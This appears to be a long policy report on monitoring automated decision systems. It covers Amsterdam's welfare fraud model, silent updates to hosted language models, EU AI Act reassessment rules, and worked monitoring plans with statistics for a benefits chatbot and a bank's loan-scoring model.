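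The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, describes a more practical plan in which investigators would check some cases at random as well as those that look suspicious. If they checked only suspicious cases, they would not learn how many errors they miss among everyone else, or whether some groups escape scrutiny. A random sample can show both and requires no model.

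The letter also shows why the city could not have relied on complaints. The city received 301 complaints about how staff treated people between 2021 and 2023, but it does not sort them further. Only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in the recorded subject.

### Whether the safeguards worked

There is a good case that Amsterdam's safeguards worked. The assessments and outside approvals had not revealed how the model would behave, and the last round of testing suggested that it was fair. Only measurements from the live trial showed that it was unfair, and the city acted on them after about 1,600 applications, before the model could affect many more people. Rotterdam, by contrast, told journalists that it had never tested whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI to a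 higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. He believes that any solution will take trial and error.

The critics think the trial should never have taken place. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said her group had opposed it partly because the system might discriminate. She said the council had always regarded the caseworkers' existing process as discriminatory too. Amnesty International (2023) considers it virtually impossible to develop such systems without bias or discrimination. De Zwart acknowledges that the city used every recommended tool, but thinks it applied them to "a fundamentally bad idea", because officials cannot predict how an individual will behave from data about the past. He would prefer an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

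The live results support the critics' prediction about bias, but they cannot settle this broader objection. Even if Smart Check had been accurate and treated every group equally, the city would still have been scoring everyone who asked it for help, and monitoring cannot determine whether that is acceptable. Stronger guardrails also do not seem to persuade the people concerned. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports a study in which a right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their fundamental rejection of it.

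The critics' strongest point is about timing. People doing an impact assessment usually start from the system's purpose and work out how to pursue it safely. By the time the Participation Council could comment, the city already had a design to defend, and it treated a call to stop as advice on which inputs to use. The EU's fundamental rights assessment may also come too late, because a deployer only has to complete it before first use, and the complaint arrangements it describes help people only once the system is running.

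Amsterdam could have put the basic question to its elected council in 2019, when changing course would have been very easy. A page or two could have described the problem, the alternatives without a model and any objections from welfare recipients. If the council had then approved the project, it would at least have had to explain why it was overruling those objections.

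## Systems built on models that the supplier changes

Amsterdam trained Smart Check itself and decided when to change it. Many organisations now build on a general-purpose model that another company runs, such as the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. Their software sends each request to the supplier or to a cloud company that hosts the model. The supplier can change the model after an organisation has signed its impact assessment, and the organisation may find out only when its system starts behaving differently.

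### How behaviour changes

Suppliers often put a new model behind an old name. Most offer a general name, or alias, that points to whichever version they currently recommend. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months.

Behaviour can also change while the model stays the same. The model's answers depend on hidden instructions (the "system prompt"), on filters that block some requests or answers, and on the tools and data sources it can use. A host may store the model's numbers less precisely to save money, which can affect the answers. Microsoft's cloud by default applies content filters that OpenAI's service does not, so two deployers of the same OpenAI model can get different answers.

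When a supplier retires a version, the deployer has to move to another. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's cloud listed it until September 10, so deployers of the same model had deadlines 143 days apart depending on which service they used.

Some changes are accidental. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on three bugs in August 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4.

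*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 hosted models from ten companies over more than four months. The checks compared the probabilities that each model gave to possible next words, and found 37 suspected changes affecting 29 models. This method can show that a model changed, but not whether a deployer's users would notice. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) anyone can download. Open weights therefore protect a deployer from changes only if it runs the model itself.

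A new version of a model may be better on average but worse at what a particular deployer needs. Chishti and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4 in which the share of generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent between March and June 2023.

### What suppliers disclose about changes

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change made without public disclosure that materially affects what users experience. By that definition, an announced change isn't silent even if a deployer misses the announcement.

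Their scorecard has 29 questions on version names, change logs, differences between a company's chatbot and its service for developers, retirement policies, safety evaluations, reproducible answers and outside monitoring. One researcher scored the suppliers using public documents and ordinary developer access, and the other then audited the evidence. Out of a possible 37 points, OpenAI scored 23, Cohere 22, Anthropic 20, Google 18, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek 15 each, AI21 12 and Meta 8. Cohere's percentage score was slightly higher than OpenAI's because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. The average score was 44 per cent.

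The individual answers are more useful to a deployer than the totals:

| What the researchers looked for | Suppliers that had it |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| Release notes or a change log | 8 of 9 |
| Published safety figures | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of how to fix an exact version | 5 of 9 |
| Terms that let outsiders benchmark the model | 3 of 9 |
| Change logs that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
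| A list of which version each alias stands for | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way for outsiders to match the model in use to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Suppliers announce new models much more reliably than they explain changes to existing ones. Only three or four of the nine suppliers (the paper gives both figures) document changes in the behaviour of particular versions. A deployer that cites a supplier's safety report in its impact assessment therefore usually can't show that the report describes the model it is using. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but developers can request a version dated August 7, 2025. The report doesn't identify the dated version that produced its figures.

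The paper also scores seven hosting companies on four criteria. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Together AI, Groq and Replicate met three, and Fireworks AI met two. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Replicate labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can check later that it is getting the identical version. These examples weaken the argument that such disclosure is technically impossible, although a supplier that wants to keep its model secret may have commercial reasons to resist.

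The scorecard measures what suppliers disclose, not how they behave. A supplier with a low score does not necessarily change its models often or carelessly, and the study could not count unannounced updates.

As a remedy, Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague legal terms such as "material change" with three triggers:

| Trigger | Example | What the supplier would have to do |
|---|---|---|
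| Capability | A large shift in benchmark results or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again |
| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to hidden instructions, filters, tools, data sources or routing | Disclose the change within a fixed period |

The paper also calls for legal protection for good-faith benchmarking, because six of the nine suppliers have terms that restrict it or could be read as restricting it. It does not set the thresholds, and it acknowledges that suppliers might tune their models to the test prompts. The component trigger would probably help deployers most. A benefits office cannot expect a general benchmark to cover its appeal deadlines, but it will know to run its own tests if it is told that a filter has changed.

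### What the Transparency Index adds

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, score 13 companies on 100 indicators, seven of which concern monitoring after release:

- a public programme that rewards people for finding flaws
- a process for outsiders to report flaws
- a policy on legal action against good-faith researchers
- reporting of security incidents
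- reporting of misuse
- coordination with governments
- a way for users to give feedback, with a summary of what they say

IBM scored seven out of seven, Writer six, AI21 Labs and OpenAI five, Amazon and Anthropic four, Google and Mistral three, and Meta two. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero. The average was 43 per cent. These appear to be the latest scores, but they cover each company's main model as of May 2025, and all the companies have since released newer models.

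Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives all 13 companies credit for having a change log, but six of them (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) disclosed no policy for numbering and retiring versions. According to the Index, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025.

Different organisations hold three kinds of information about a model after its release. Information on integration and use covers which products contain the model and how much people use it, and the supplier holds most of it. Application-level information covers what people ask a particular product and how it responds, which the deployer knows best. Information on impacts and incidents covers who benefited or came to harm, and it is scattered among users, advice centres, courts and regulators. In the Index,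 companies scored 25 per cent on usage data and 29 per cent on impact, a category that mainly covers who uses the model and in which products. IBM and Writer, which sell mostly to businesses, said they lacked information from deployers about how people use their models.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's separate rules for suppliers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, with penalties from August 2, 2026. A supplier can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, which covers documentation, monitoring and reporting updates. Suppliers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also report serious incidents. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that these suppliers must decide who inside the company is responsible for overseeing, owning and monitoring risks, and for providing assurance.

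By December 2025, seven of the companies in the Index had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney had not signed.

The code imposes no duties on deployers, but it can help them indirectly because suppliers must give documentation to companies that build AI systems on their models. A benefits office that builds its own chatbot on a supplier's model would be entitled to this documentation, but one that buys a finished chatbot would depend on the seller to pass the information on. Incident reports go to the authorities, so a deployer may never see them.

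### When a changed system needs a new assessment

Colorado's repealed 2024 Act and the EU's AI Act both require a new assessment after a sufficiently large change, but they define such a change differently:

| | Colorado's 2024 Act (repealed) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which change counts | A deliberate change that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination | A change that the supplier's first conformity assessment did not foresee or plan, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose |
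| Exception for planned learning | Changes from continued learning that the deployer, or its contractor, set out in advance in the first impact assessment, and that the technical documentation includes | Changes from continued learning that the supplier set out in advance in its first conformity assessment and technical documentation |
| Who assesses again | The deployer, within 90 days of the change becoming available | The provider, through a new conformity assessment |

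Colorado's exception covered only a system that kept learning, so a supplier that swapped one model for another could not have relied on it. The EU's definition excludes any change that the supplier foresaw or planned in its first conformity assessment, which is the supplier's check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for a Brussels research centre whose members include Microsoft and Apple, points out that suppliers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to write that assessment. A seller of hiring software could plan for regular upgrades of the underlying model and avoid reassessing each one. That is reasonable if the plan includes tests that every upgrade must pass, but a plan that only mentions "future model versions" would defeat the purpose of the assessment.

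Even a planned change to one system can make another work less well. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system rates patients' surgical risk before an operation, and another uses the rating to decide how readily to send alerts on the ward. The supplier of the first system recalibrates it as planned, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ratings now mean something slightly different, so the alerts may get worse although nobody has changed the second system. The risk to patients has changed, but neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

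Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*, argues that the underlying legal question is when an updated system is still the same system. In the paper's example, an emergency department uses software to sort patients by priority. During a respiratory disease outbreak, the supplier retrains the software overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy remains stable, but the explanations become useless to the doctors who have to speak to patients' families. The supplier insists that the system is the same, while many clinicians want a new assessment.

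The Act does not clearly settle this dispute. Its definition requires that a change actually affect compliance, whereas the explanatory Recital 128 refers to any change that "may affect" it. The Act also has no test for whether two copies in use at the same time are the same system. In Ferrario's example, twelve institutions have licences for the software. If one hospital's engineers alter their copy and it fails, the regulator has no clear rule for deciding whether the other eleven must act too.

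Ferrario suggests combining accuracy, safety, fairness and other qualities into an overall level of trustworthiness, and considering reassessment when the system drops to a lower level. This would avoid a new assessment for every small fluctuation. But an overall level can hide a serious decline in one quality, so Chishti and colleagues recommend testing each kind of risk separately. Their approach is safer for deployers, because better answers to other people's questions don't help someone who misses an appeal deadline because of a wrong answer.

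In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Whatever the guidelines contain, the test for substantial modification will apply only to high-risk systems. So a deployer whose chatbot only explains the rules may have no legal duty to reassess it after an update, however much its answers change.

### What a deployer can do

The simplest precaution is to request a dated version of the model instead of the alias. Fixing the version prevents the most obvious unexpected changes, but the supplier may still change filters or routing, and will eventually retire the version. Fixing the version also preserves its faults, so a deployer should plan when to switch to a newer one.

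The deployer can address part of this problem in its contract with the supplier. The contract should require notice before the supplier changes the model, its hidden instructions, its filters or its data sources, and a period when both the old and new versions are available. It should also require every answer to carry a version identifier that the deployer can log. Because many standard terms restrict benchmarking, the deployer needs express permission to test the system and share the results with regulators. A small organisation may have to accept the supplier's standard terms, but it could ask for these commitments from the firm that builds its application, which may be keener to win the contract.

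Notice of a model change is of little use unless the deployer can tell how the change affects its own system. To do this, the deployer needs a fixed set of test cases, grouped by the harm a wrong answer could cause. It should rerun them at every announced change and on a regular schedule to catch unannounced updates. The tests should cover the whole application, including the deployer's own instructions and documents, because a new model may respond to them differently.

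Chishti and colleagues propose such a routine, with a minimum score for each group and a rule that blocks updates that fall short. They tried it with 25 programming tasks on seven Claude models, running each task three to five times. Tasks involving databases and logins gave stable results, while those requiring a strict output format varied more between versions. One database program passed every test on one day and failed a safety check the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change, but identical requests also gave varying results in their other tests, so chance could explain the failure. They acknowledge that nobody has established how many repetitions are enough or where to set the thresholds.

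Finally, the deployer needs a fallback, such as an older version, another supplier's model, or staff with a written set of answers. It should run the same tests on any substitute model before relying on it.

### A benefits chatbot after an update

Suppose a city benefits office runs a benefits chatbot that calls the model through the supplier's alias. Its advisers have written 200 test questions and listed the facts that each correct answer must contain. Every Monday, software submits each question to the chatbot five times, and advisers mark the 1,000 answers. If any group scores below 90 per cent, the head of the advice service must switch to the fallback within one working day and record the decision.

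On Tuesday, March 9, 2027, the supplier points the alias to a new version. The next Monday's results, with invented figures, look like this:

| Group of questions | Answers | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | 500 | 455 (91%) | 480 (96%) |
| Appeals and deadlines | 200 | 190 (95%) | 164 (82%) |
| Urgent need, such as eviction | 150 | 144 (96%) | 146 (97%) |
| Cases to pass to a person | 150 | 141 (94%) | 144 (96%) |
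| Total | 1,000 | 930 (93.0%) | 934 (93.4%) |

The overall score has risen slightly, so an office that looked only at the total would have accepted the update. But the score for the group of questions on appeals has fallen below the threshold. Five questions that passed every time before the update now fail every time, and they account for 25 of the 26 additional failures in that group. This pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. The old version told people they had one month to appeal, while the new one advises them to "contact the office promptly". The new advice isn't false, but someone who follows it could miss the deadline.

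The head of the advice service switches back to the older version, which is still available under its dated name. The office then adds an instruction to state the deadline in answers about appeals. It reruns all 200 questions because the instruction might make other answers worse. It adopts the new version only when every group passes.

If the chatbot has 1,000 conversations a day and 5 per cent are about appeals, about 300 people asked about appeals in the six days before the test. At the new failure rate, 54 of them got an inadequate answer, compared with 15 at the old rate. If the office tested only every three months, more than 800 people could have got an inadequate answer before the test. The office could detect such failures sooner, with little effort, by asking the chatbot ten questions about deadlines every day. Its log of version identifiers shows which conversations took place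 after the update, so it can contact the people who left their details.

The test set also needs maintenance. When the benefit rules change, correct answers will be marked wrong unless the answer sheet is updated. And if staff keep adjusting the instructions until the same 200 questions pass, the score will become less meaningful, an example of Goodhart's law. The office should add new questions from real conversations and complaints, while keeping enough of the old ones to compare versions.

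### Assistants that take actions

An assistant that can file an appeal or change a claimant's address needs further controls, because people may not notice a wrong action until it has taken effect. To investigate a wrong action, the office needs both a transcript of the conversation and a record of each action, showing what the assistant did, in which system, with what data, on whose authority and with which version of the model. The systems that carry out the actions should produce this record, since the assistant's own account may be wrong.

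Permissions limit the damage a changed model can do. The office could let the assistant read a claimant's file and draft an appeal but require the claimant to confirm before the appeal is filed. It could also bar the assistant from changing bank details and cap the number of files it can open in an hour. The office's own systems should enforce these limits, because a limit that exists only as an instruction to the model may stop working after an update. The tests must also change to cover the assistant's actions. For example, the office can use a copy of the system with fictitious claimants to check whether a new version files an appeal where the old one would have asked first.

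Suppliers may also update a product that deployers already use so that it can take actions. Schnurr warns that an AI assistant with this ability, if connected to an organisation's systems, could contribute to high-risk decisions even though nobody deployed it for that purpose. Schnurr adds that the Act does not make clear who would then be responsible. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines would extend the high-risk category to linked actions that serve a high-risk purpose. Until the guidelines are final, the office can keep new abilities switched off by default and assess each one before giving it access to claimants' records.

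## A worked monitoring plan for a loan-screening system

A bank that screens loan applications cannot write down the correct answers before an update, as the benefits office could with its test questions. It learns whether a borrower repays only months after lending, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its monitoring plan therefore has to combine several imperfect measures.

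Suppose a bank in an EU country receives 1,400 applications for personal loans a month, 1,000 from men and 400 from women. It has bought a scoring model that estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting within 12 months. Loan officers see the score and make the decision. The bank plans to start using the model in January 2028, a month after the EU's duties for deployers begin. The figures are invented, but a real bank would use the same calculations.

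### From one sentence to a plan

The bank's draft impact assessment has one sentence on monitoring: "We will monitor performance regularly and keep a human in the loop." "Performance" could mean repayments, equal treatment or whether the software is running. A check once a year would count as regular, and an officer who accepts each recommendation in ten seconds would count as a human in the loop. "We" also leaves unclear which employees are responsible.

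The rewritten version has the five marks of an operational description, plus a data source and a deadline:

| Measure | Data source | Trigger | Owner | Action | Deadline | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant mix: stability index of the scores, monthly | Score log | 0.1 or more | Credit risk manager | Find which inputs changed, and why | 10 working days | Index, cause, decision |
| Equal treatment: women's approval rate divided by men's, over three months | Decision log | Below 0.9; below 0.8 | Chief risk officer | Below 0.9, explain the gap; below 0.8, stop using the score | One month; two working days | Figures with intervals, explanation |
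| Early errors: new loans with a missed payment in the first three months, by quarter | Payment records | 6.4% or more, against 5% in the first quarter | Credit risk manager | Have a second officer check loans near the cut-off; call the supplier | 10 working days | Figures, supplier's reply |
| Defaults within 12 months, by month of lending | Payment records | Outside the range forecast at launch | Chief risk officer | Recalibrate or replace the model | Three months | Forecast and result |
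| Wrong refusals: 50 random refusals a month, reread without the score | Second officer's decisions | 6 or more that the second officer would approve | Head of lending | Reopen those cases and look for a common cause | Five working days | Both decisions, with reasons |
| Human review: 20 test files a quarter with a wrong score | Officers' decisions on them | Fewer than 15 corrected | Compliance officer | Retrain staff; require two signatures for a refusal | One month | Results by team |
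| Model version | Identifier on every score | Any unapproved change | IT manager | Stop scoring until the new version passes tests on past applications | Same day | Version, test results |

Most rows replace "regularly" with a stated interval, such as monthly for scores and quarterly for missed payments, which take longer to accumulate. Two rows replace "a human in the loop", one for the refusals people make and one for whether they notice a wrong score.

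The trigger for refusals allows for ordinary disagreement. Before launch, the bank had pairs of officers read the same files without any score, and they disagreed on about 2 in 50. At that rate, six or more disagreements would occur by chance in only about one month in 70.

A head of lending whose bonus depends on the number of loans should not be the only person who can stop the software. The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three bank regulators issued together in April 2026, describes the right critic as someone with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to bring about change. Kim and colleagues go further, setting out in a matrix how much each group, from managers to the people affected, should be involved at each stage of a system's life.

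The American guidance is otherwise less helpful to applicants, because it defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences and does not mention discrimination. A model that wrongly refuses reliable borrowers may cost a bank very little, so a plan based only on that definition could leave out the second and fifth rows.

The bank's table also has gaps. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The table mostly covers functionality and human factors. The bank's IT department already tracks outages and break-ins, which covers operations and security. Nobody at the bank can see large-scale impacts, such as whether refused applicants turn to lenders who charge far more.

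### Notices and appeals

The draft's sentence on transparency is no better: "Customers will be informed that AI is used and may appeal." The bank rewrites it in the same way:

| Measure | Data source | Trigger | Owner | Action | Deadline | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices that match the model version in use | Notice texts, score log | Any mismatch | Head of customer service | Correct the notice and send it again | Two working days | Text, version, dates |
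| Notices that did not arrive | Bounced emails, returned letters | More than 2% in a week | Head of customer service | Use another route; restart the time limit for appeals | Five working days | Delivery status for each applicant |
| Appeals per 100 refusals, by group, over six months | Appeals log | One group's rate below half of another's | Compliance officer | Phone 30 refused applicants and ask what they understood | One month | Rates, answers |
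| Successful appeals, by group, over six months | Appeals log | More than 25% in any group | Chief risk officer | Look for a common cause and reopen similar refusals | One month | Outcomes, reasons |

A notice can become false when the model changes. If a new version starts using an applicant's spending records, a notice that mentions only income and debts is no longer accurate. Putting the model's version number on each notice also helps with appeals, because the officer reviewing a refusal can see which version produced the score.

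Delivery data show only that a message arrived. An applicant may delete it unread or not understand it, so the plan includes phone calls.

The bank needs to count appeals by group because a low number can mean either that applicants are satisfied or that they don't know they can appeal. Suppose that over six months it refuses 2,400 men and 1,152 women. Of the men, 120 appeal (5 per cent) and 24 win. Of the women, 29 appeal (2.5 per cent) and 12 win. Women appeal half as often, but 41 per cent of their appeals succeed, compared with 20 per cent of men's. The bank would miss this difference if it counted only the total of 149 appeals. Perhaps only women with very strong cases appeal. Many wrongly refused women may also never appeal, so the bank should reread a sample of refusals that nobody contested.

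### The stability index

The population stability index measures how far the mix of applicants has moved from an earlier baseline. The bank ran the model silently in late 2027, without showing officers the scores, and divided the applicants into five equal bands from riskiest to safest. It therefore expects 20 per cent of later applicants in each band. For each band, it subtracts the expected share from the actual share and multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of actual divided by expected. The index is the sum of the results:

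| Band | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual/expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (riskiest) | 20% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| 5 (safest) | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.135 |

Under a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. By that rule, 0.135 is a small change.

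*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that the rule has a weak basis. The cut-offs are the same regardless of the number of applicants or bands, although both affect how large the index can be by chance. The index is also infinite if any band has no applicants.

A bank can use simulation to work out how large the index could get by chance. It draws 1,400 simulated applicants at random from the expected shares, calculates the index, repeats this thousands of times and notes the value that only 5 per cent of the draws exceed. With five bands, that value is about 0.007, so an index of 0.135 is far too large to be chance. But the bank can't use 0.007 as its trigger, because harmless shifts would exceed it most months. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe the same problem with another test, in which a rise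 in the share of men among 100,000 clients from 50 to 50.5 per cent is statistically significant, though no practitioner would care about it.

They suggest two alternatives. One is the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each band. Here it is 85 per cent, meaning that 15 per cent of applicants would have to change bands to restore the old pattern. A loan officer can understand this without training in statistics. The other is a weighted effect size, for which they recommend a cut-off of 0.1. It is 0.15 in this example, so a shift classed as small under the usual rule would count as practically significant. The bank requires someone to look for a cause when the stability index reaches 0.1. This is a sensible use for a rough threshold, since an unnecessary check does little harm.

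The index also doesn't show whether applicants have become riskier or safer. If the actual shares were reversed, with 30 per cent in the riskiest band and 10 per cent in the safest, it would still be 0.135. It also can't distinguish a change in applicants from a change in measurement. In an example from Du Pisanie and colleagues, a model treats recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. When a new lender checks everyone's credit record for its advertising, the whole population looks riskier. Two changes can also cancel each other out in the final score, so the bank should calculate the index for each important input too.

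### Comparing approval rates

In January the bank approves 600 of 1,000 men (60 per cent) and 208 of 400 women (52 per cent). The ratio of the women's approval rate to the men's is 0.87.

The usual way to estimate how much chance could have affected this ratio is to work with its logarithm. The logarithm's standard error, a measure of the expected random variation, is the square root of (1 − 0.60)/600 + (1 − 0.52)/208, which is 0.0545. Dividing and multiplying 0.87 by e raised to the power 1.96 × 0.0545 gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.78 to 0.96. Because this interval includes 0.8, one month's figures are not enough to tell whether the underlying ratio is below 0.8.

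If the same rates continue for three months, the interval narrows to between 0.81 and 0.92, so the plan uses three months of data. With a true ratio of 0.87, a monthly figure would fall below 0.8 about one month in 14, and the bank would keep suspending the model unnecessarily. A three-month figure would fall below 0.8 less than 1 per cent of the time, but it would take longer to show a sudden problem.

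The 0.8 threshold comes from a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted for hiring in the 1970s, and it has no particular justification in lending. A ratio of 0.75 could arise because women applied for larger loans relative to their incomes. The ratio could also be as high as 0.95 when the model treats similar applicants differently, if the women who applied had better credit records. So the bank must also compare men and women with similar incomes, debts and loan sizes, and check whether the women it approves pay higher interest.

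### How many cases, and how many alarms

The bank counts a loan as an early error if the borrower misses a payment in the first three months. Suppose the rate is 5 per cent, and the bank wants to notice a rise to 7 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise. The number of loans it needs in each period is roughly

7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / (0.07 − 0.05)² ≈ 2,200.

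The 7.85 comes from the two chosen risks. The bank approves about 808 loans a month, so it takes just under three months to make 2,200 loans and can compare quarters but not months. For women alone, with 208 approvals a month, each comparison period would have to last almost 11 months.

The trigger has to be lower than 7 per cent. If the bank waited for the recorded rate to reach 7 per cent, it would miss about half of the quarters in which the true rate was 7 per cent, because random variation lowers the recorded rate as often as it raises it. If each period has 2,200 loans and the error rate in the first is 5 per cent, a rate of about 6.4 per cent in the second is statistically significant.

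Comparing each quarter with a fixed forecast instead of an earlier quarter would require only about 1,000 loans, because only one of the two numbers would be subject to chance. This is a practical reason to put forecasts in the impact assessment. But the forecast may be wrong, in which case the difference the bank detects could be an error in its forecast.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If the bank runs 20 independent checks each month, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm that month is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20), and the bank should expect about 12 a year. Real checks overlap because they use the same applicants, so the 64 per cent is somewhat too high. But staff who investigate a dozen false alarms a year will soon stop investigating properly.

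One remedy is to make every check stricter. Lowering the risk for each from 5 to 0.25 per cent reduces the overall risk to about 5 per cent, but the bank would then need 4,200 loans in each period instead of 2,200. The bank could also act only when new data confirm the first result, which would delay action by a month or a quarter, or reserve its strict response for the checks where a mistake does the most harm. Similarly, a framework for examiners from the OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, suggests that controls could increase with the consequences of a failure, and that the sophistication of the technology is a poor guide to how much control is needed. The framework is mainly for generative AI, but the principle suits a loan score.

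### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Du Pisanie and colleagues define a default as three missed payments within 12 months, so the bank cannot fully judge its January 2028 loans until January 2029. With 808 loans and a forecast default rate of 5 per cent, it should expect about 40 defaults, and any number from 29 to 52 would be consistent with the forecast.

Until then the bank depends on the stability index and early missed payments, and neither is a good substitute. In a recession, applicants may have the same incomes and debts on paper as earlier applicants, so the index will hardly move while their ability to repay gets worse. Early missed payments would show this sooner, though some borrowers miss a payment only because they forgot to make a bank transfer.

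The bank never learns whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, so a model that refuses too many can look excellent. This gap also affects training. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that lenders train their models on accepted applicants, and that the models then perform worse when they screen everyone. "Reject inference" techniques estimate the missing outcomes. They can improve a model, but they are a weak basis for monitoring it, because the bank would be checking one set of estimates against another.

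Random review is more reliable. Each month a second officer rereads 50 refused applications, chosen at random, without seeing the score or the first decision. This can reveal refusals that make no sense to an experienced lender, but not a prejudice that both officers share.

The bank can learn whether refused applicants would have repaid only by lending to some of them. Each month it could approve 20 applicants chosen at random from those just below the cut-off and lend each at most €1,000, which would limit its losses to €20,000 a month. If 15 per cent of the 240 loans made in a year defaulted, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the default rate would run from about 10 to 20 per cent, which is precise enough to show whether the cut-off is badly placed. The strongest objection is that a loan someone can't repay harms the borrower too. The bank should therefore include only applicants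 who pass a separate affordability check, and its lawyers should confirm that consumer credit rules allow the scheme.

### Sensitive data

The bank knows its applicants' sex and age, which are not special categories of data under EU data protection law. Ethnic origin, religion and health are, so a bank that wants to know whether its model disadvantages an ethnic minority has to collect information it normally should not hold.

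In July 2026 the European Union added Article 4a to the AI Act to deal with this. Deployers may "exceptionally" use such data to detect and correct bias, as far as this is strictly necessary and the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must meet six conditions:

1. No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job effectively.
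2. Technical limits prevent reuse, and the deployer applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the deployer documents it.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to them.
5. The deployer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

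The bank could ask applicants a voluntary question about their ethnic origin after the decision, keep the answers apart from the lending files, and let two analysts compare approval rates once a year. Under the fourth condition, it could not send the answers to its supplier, though it could presumably send totals that identify nobody. Guessing ethnic origin from surnames would not avoid the rules, because the guesses would probably be sensitive data too.

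Even then the result may be imprecise. If 30 per cent of applicants answer and a tenth of those belong to the minority, a year's data would cover about 500 minority applicants. If the approval rate were 52 per cent for the minority and 60 per cent for everyone else, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates would run from 0.79 to 0.95. People who answer such questions may also differ from those who don't.

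The fifth condition requires the bank, once it has corrected a bias, to delete the data that would show whether the correction lasts. Amsterdam's correction failed as soon as the city used it on new applicants. To check its own correction, the bank would have to start again with answers from later applicants.

The digital rights network EDRi takes the opposite view of the amendment. Its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) lists the use of special category data among the areas where the EU has weakened or complicated safeguards. A file of loan applicants' ethnic origins is dangerous if it leaks or if the bank's later managers use it for something else. But without such a file, nobody can tell members of the minority whether the bank treats them equally. Article 4a lets the bank decide whether to keep one, and the bank has reasons to prefer not to know whether it treats applicants equally.

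### Lenders with few applicants

Most of the numbers in the bank's tables would be useless to a credit union that receives 60 applications and makes 35 new loans a month. Its stability index would exceed 0.1 by chance about one month in five. The credit union would need more than five years to make 2,200 loans. With the same approval rates as the bank, its ratio after a full year would be 0.87, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.01, so it could not rule out either equal treatment or a serious gap.

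It may not have the staff either. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops warned that organisations without enough AI experts risk "blind spots and overconfidence".

US regulators have responded by asking less of small banks. The Federal Reserve's guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and no bank of any size will face supervisory criticism for ignoring it. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, the OCC had already clarified that community banks need not validate their models every year. This saves small banks money, but their applicants face the same model as a large bank's applicants.

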